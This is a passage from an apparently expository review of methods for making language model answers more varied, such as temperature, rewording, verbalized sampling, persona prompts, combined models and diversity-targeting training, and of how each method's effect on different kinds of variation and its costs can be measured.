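Developers can try to make a model's answers more varied by changing the sampling method, the prompt, the number of models that contribute, or what training rewards. Most tests of these methods report a rise in an overall diversity score. A higher score doesn't show which part of the variation grew, or whether the answers better serve someone who asks about compulsory voting.

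### A higher score that helps nobody

Suppose a model gives everyone the same answers to ten yes-or-no questions, eight yeses and two noes. The public is evenly divided on every question, and each user agrees with the model on five of the ten. The developer makes the model more random, so that it gives its old answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer 20% of the time, regardless of who asks. The last column shows a model that instead always presents both sides without choosing one.

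| | Before | More random | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled entropy (bits) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Between questions | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Between users | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the public | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance that an answer includes the user's own view | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The added randomness improves both the pooled score and the distance from the public, but it increases only repeat variation. Each user now finds their own view in 80% of the answers on five questions and 20% on the other five, so the average is still 50%. Someone who asked the same question five times would have a 67% chance of seeing the less common answer at least once, but few people are likely to do that. The both-sides model gets the worst scores even though its answers include every user's view.

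To test a remedy fairly, researchers need to specify which part of the variation it should increase, then compare results with and without it, using the same questions, users and number of draws.

| Remedy | What should rise | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Repeat variation | Views change, not just wording, and the text still makes sense |
| Random rewording | Repeat variation | The versions ask the same question, and new views appear |
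| Several answers with probabilities | Coverage if users see the list; repeat variation if software picks one answer | The answers users receive, not the stated probabilities |
| Role prompts | Repeat variation if roles are random; between-user variation if they depend on the user | Several draws for each role |
| Several models combined | Coverage, steerability or the match with a population | A single model given the same number of answers and the same length |
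| Training | Whatever the reward or training data target | New questions, with views collected from people |

### Temperature and wording

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why raising the temperature often restores so little variety. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. In some of their tests, the top option was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. If it were 1.2 million times as likely, raising the temperature from 1 to 2, the highest setting available, would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely. Restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, which would turn ordinary prose into nonsense.

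Yun, An and colleagues likewise found in *The Price of Format* that answers stayed similar at high temperatures in tasks such as completing stories. Changing the temperature can have a larger effect when the probabilities are less lopsided, as with the small Llama model whose responses Jo moved closer to survey answers.

Rewording the prompt can have a large effect on the embeddings of models' answers. Jiang and colleagues had found that one alternative sampling method made little difference and concluded that only changes in training could fix homogeneity, so Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewording. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings, and collected 50 answers for each combination of model, topic and prompt. In one rewording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out what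 most models would write and then do something else.

| | Plain request | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of directions in the embeddings, one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| The same, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97–3.99 |
| Share of the most common idea, among answers with a clear idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Answers that the labelling model could not classify | 20% | 39–45% |

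The embedding measure nearly tripled for the pooled answers, while the number of distinct ideas did not change significantly. The test of ideas was weak, because at least ten of the 12 topics had to move in the same direction for a significant result, and in the strongest result only eight did (p = 0.39). The most common idea appeared less often, but so many answers became unclassifiable that it's hard to tell, without reading them, whether they contain new ideas or are just obscure.

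Jang and colleagues randomly varied the phrasing of opinion questions and the order of the options from call to call. This reduced the distance between the models' answers and Pew survey answers by 21%, from 0.46 to about 0.36. Part of that gain could come from the option-order bias that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, so researchers should compare the results for each order here too.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

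Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace some of the lost variety to the people whose ratings guide post-training. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the more typical text, meaning text that a model without post-training was more likely to produce. Suppose the reward in training includes α times the logarithm of that probability, and a penalty of strength β holds the model close to its starting point. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

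(original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any preference for typical text makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. If γ is 3, a 70–30 split becomes 93–7.

In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for five answers and the probability of each. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but asking for several jokes with their probabilities can recover more of the variety the model learned from text. On a poetry task, a model kept 67% of the diversity it had before post-training when prompted this way, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time.

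Asking for a list of answers may increase variety more than asking for their probabilities. On a four-point scale of variety, people rated jokes written one at a time 1.83, jokes from a plain list of five 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks for the probabilities, did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. The Community Alignment dataset relied on a similar effect by having one model write its candidate answers together.

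For opinions, Jang and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4o to predict the answers to 100 survey questions. When it answered as each of 100 personas, the average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46. In a check that repeated persona prompts 50 times, 57% of the persona–question pairs got the same answer every time. When GPT-4o instead described the public's split in a single reply, the distance fell to 0.22. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that describing the distribution was generally more accurate, although models trained specifically on human behaviour did better when they simulated people one at a time.

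A model's ability to describe how public opinion is divided doesn't change the answer it gives when someone asks for its view. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) warns that the distribution a model describes can have the same shape as human opinion without reflecting the model's most likely answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B included 34 or 35 travel destinations when it described a distribution, but its choices were much less varied when it had to name one at a time.

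A product that shows the whole list gives users more coverage. A product that shows a single answer from the list adds repeat variation, but it has to choose answers according to their stated probabilities. Otherwise, a view held by 5% of people could appear as often as one held by 60%. One version of the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, which increases diversity further but could leave out the most widely held views.

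### Role prompts and conversation formats

In *More Is Not More*, Yao tested several remedies on the same 100 open questions from real chats. Seven models answered under 19 conditions. Fifteen of these combined five levels of persona with three formats. The levels were:

- no persona;
- a one-sentence occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher";
- the occupation with a name, age, race, gender and location;
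- about 60 words that add education, income, marital status, religion and politics;
- about 150 words of biography on top of that profile.

Every level above the first used the same 20 invented people. They gave single answers or took part in a three-round interview with neutral follow-up questions. The third format was a three-round group discussion among only five of them, whom Yao chose to differ as much as possible demographically. The four remaining conditions were simpler alternatives: an instruction to consider diverse perspectives, a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7, a list of demographic keywords, and a short personality description.

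To compare such different formats, Yao had DeepSeek V3.2 break each response into single opinions, meaning judgements or value claims that someone could agree or disagree with. The model left out facts, practical advice, hedges and anything a persona said about itself. One extracted opinion was that people often misinterpret assertiveness as aggression. Human checkers judged 98.2% of 398 extracted items correct. An embedding model then represented each opinion numerically.

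Yao measured diversity at two levels, always within a single question. Alpha diversity is the average distance between opinions from the same condition. Beta diversity is how much opinions differ between two conditions, measured partly by the share of opinion clusters in one condition that have no close match in the other. Conditions take the place of the forest plots in the ecological version.

The occupation alone produced most of the gain in alpha diversity. In every model, it raised diversity on more questions than it lowered it, by a margin of at least 62 out of 100. Adding basic demographic details reduced diversity in three of the models. People who compared 42 matched pairs of responses judged the occupation-only response broader in 38.1% of cases and the more detailed one broader in 28.6%, but this difference wasn't significant. Adding about 60 more words made almost no difference,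 and adding the biography helped a little. Even the full biography increased the average distance between opinions within a single answer by only 13.6%.

The diversity instruction, the keywords and the higher temperature had negligible effects. Adding personality descriptions produced about 37% of the gain from adding an occupation. The temperature result covers only an increase from 0.7 to 1.0, but it is consistent with the calculation by Jang and colleagues.

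The interview and the discussion seemed to produce largely different opinions. On average, 79% of the clusters had no match in the other format, compared with about 30% when Yao split one set of answers at random. Yao concludes that roughly half the opinions from each format are missing from the other, and recommends using both. The 30% baseline may be too low, though, because it comes from answers without personas, and more varied answers overlap less by chance. Splitting the interview answers in half would give a fairer baseline. Full biographies increased the number of opinion categories by 82% in interviews but by only 15% in discussions, where each persona could read what the others had said.

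These results concern the range of opinions, not which side the answers supported, so the answers may have raised more considerations while reaching the same verdict. In the single-answer format, each persona also answered each question only once, so lasting differences between personas cannot be separated from random variation.

For a chatbot's real users, the effect of assigning the model a role depends on how the software chooses it. If the software picks an occupation at random, it produces repeat variation by having the model answer as, say, a schoolteacher or an engineer, which the user didn't request. If it picks a role that resembles the user, it may create between-user variation by stereotyping them. More detailed personas can worsen the stereotyping, since Suchecki and Florès found that personas determined models' answers much more than the same attributes predicted people's. *Prompt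 changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes that improve the match with individuals can worsen the match with the overall distribution.

### Combining several models

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, combined a main model with six smaller ones, which they had trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. All six comment on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

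- For Overton pluralism, it summarizes them in a single answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers from that.
- For distributional pluralism, it calculates the probability of each answer separately after reading each comment, then averages the results, giving each community a weight such as its share of the population.

In the last mode, if one comment leads to a 90–10 split and another to 10–90, weighting them equally gives a 50–50 split. Everyone who asks still gets the same probabilities, so this only adds variation between repeated answers to the same question.

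The method increased coverage of relevant values by 27.8% for Llama 2 13B and 50.3% for ChatGPT, compared with the best alternative tested. The gain in steerability was smaller: when asked to answer survey questions as a particular group, ChatGPT picked the group's most common answer 56.4% of the time, up from 53.1%. Adding another small model can help represent a missing community without retraining the main model, but someone has to notice that the community is missing and find enough of its writing.

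People can also work with two models at once. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, randomly assigned participants to write essays alone, with one assistant, or with Claude and ChatGPT in complementary roles. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The analysis covered 247 people.

| | Alone | One assistant | Two assistants |
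|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in essay quality (five-point scale) | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With two assistants, the essays were about as varied as essays people wrote alone. This is more direct evidence than most of these tests provide, because it comes from what people wrote. But the difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), and the experiment changed both the number of models and their roles at the same time. Assigning the two roles to two copies of one model would show whether a second company's model is necessary.

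### Training for variety

Training can target any part of the variation, depending on what it rewards.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, target the difference among several answers to one prompt. They multiply each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, so an unusual but poor answer still scores low. Ordinary training for quality cut a Llama 8B model's average number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. With their method, the average was 5.49 and quality improved more. When asked to suggest a shop for a wallet, a larger Llama model named Amazon all four times before this training. Afterwards it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. Nothing about the user had changed, so this is repeat variation.

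*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models on many examples from sources that naturally vary, such as different people's survey answers. The model reads a description of the source and predicts one example after another. It predicts best by matching the overall spread before it has seen any examples, then adapting to a person after seeing several of their answers. The method could therefore increase both repeat variation and between-user variation.

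They tested it on GlobalOpinionQA survey questions kept out of the training data. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers, where lower is better.

| Model | Before post-training | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Spectrum Tuning did much better than ordinary post-training, but the models already had at least three-quarters of that advantage before any post-training. The method mainly improved reliability, raising the share of probability that models put on valid answers from about half to over 90%. Evidence that it adapts to individuals is weaker. After seeing some of a person's World Values Survey answers, Gemma predicted others correctly 42.6% of the time with Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% before post-training, and 40.4%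 after ordinary post-training.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* rewards a model for covering reference views within a single answer. The model lists perspectives and then summarizes them. The reward is up to 1.5 points for the share of reference views covered, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition, and up to 0.2 for the format. Each listed perspective can match only one reference view, so a vague statement can't count several times. Without the reward for avoiding repetition, answers kept getting longer during training. When that reward was as large as the one for coverage, coverage fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference views.

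| | Coverage of the method's own reference views (0–100) | OP-Bench score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B after the training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model clearly beat GPT-5.4 on the first test but not on OP-Bench, which uses opinions that people wrote. A language model generated the reference views for the first test, and the training data came from the same collection. Part of the lead on that test may therefore reflect familiarity with how perspectives are defined in that collection. A judge model also scored OP-Bench, so people still need to say whether the answers represent them. As with any Overton target, a model that succeeds here should still show little variation within each question.

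### Costs of added variety

Methods meant to restore variety can lower quality. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers at once made its creative writing worse, though less so in larger models, and that having the model reason first avoided the loss. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning generally did worse on standard tests of ability than models with ordinary post-training. In the essay experiment, people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. Some measured losses may be due to the judge's preferences rather than worse answers, because the judge models in the newspaper-debate study preferred common arguments. Ratings from people who don't know which answers came from the remedy would help distinguish these explanations.

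Models can also invent views that nobody holds. If people hold three positions on a question and a researcher asks a model for five, at least two must be repetitions or inventions. Inventions raise diversity scores, and Yao acknowledges that the measures in *More Is Not More* could reward implausible or irrelevant opinions. Varied answers can still miss arguments that people do make. Asking for deliberately different essays on newspaper debates recovered only about half of people's main arguments. To check for invented views, researchers can show each new view to a varied group of people and ask whether they hold it or know someone who does. A view that nobody recognizes may still be a useful argument, but it shouldn't count towards representing the public.

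Role prompts can also produce stereotypes. A set of 20 personas can look diverse because the teacher always talks about children and the farmer always talks about subsidies. Yao suggests that demographic details may have reduced diversity by triggering such stereotypes. Researchers can test for this by drawing several answers for each role and comparing the disagreement among them with the disagreement among real teachers or farmers.

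Finally, a remedy can add variation where there should be none. In *Modular Pluralism*, models with ordinary post-training were confident on clear-cut moral questions and overconfident on ambiguous ones. Combining them with the smaller models made them less certain on both. Including some settled questions in every test would reveal this problem. The remedy should widen the range of answers about compulsory voting without making the model less reliable about the capital of France.
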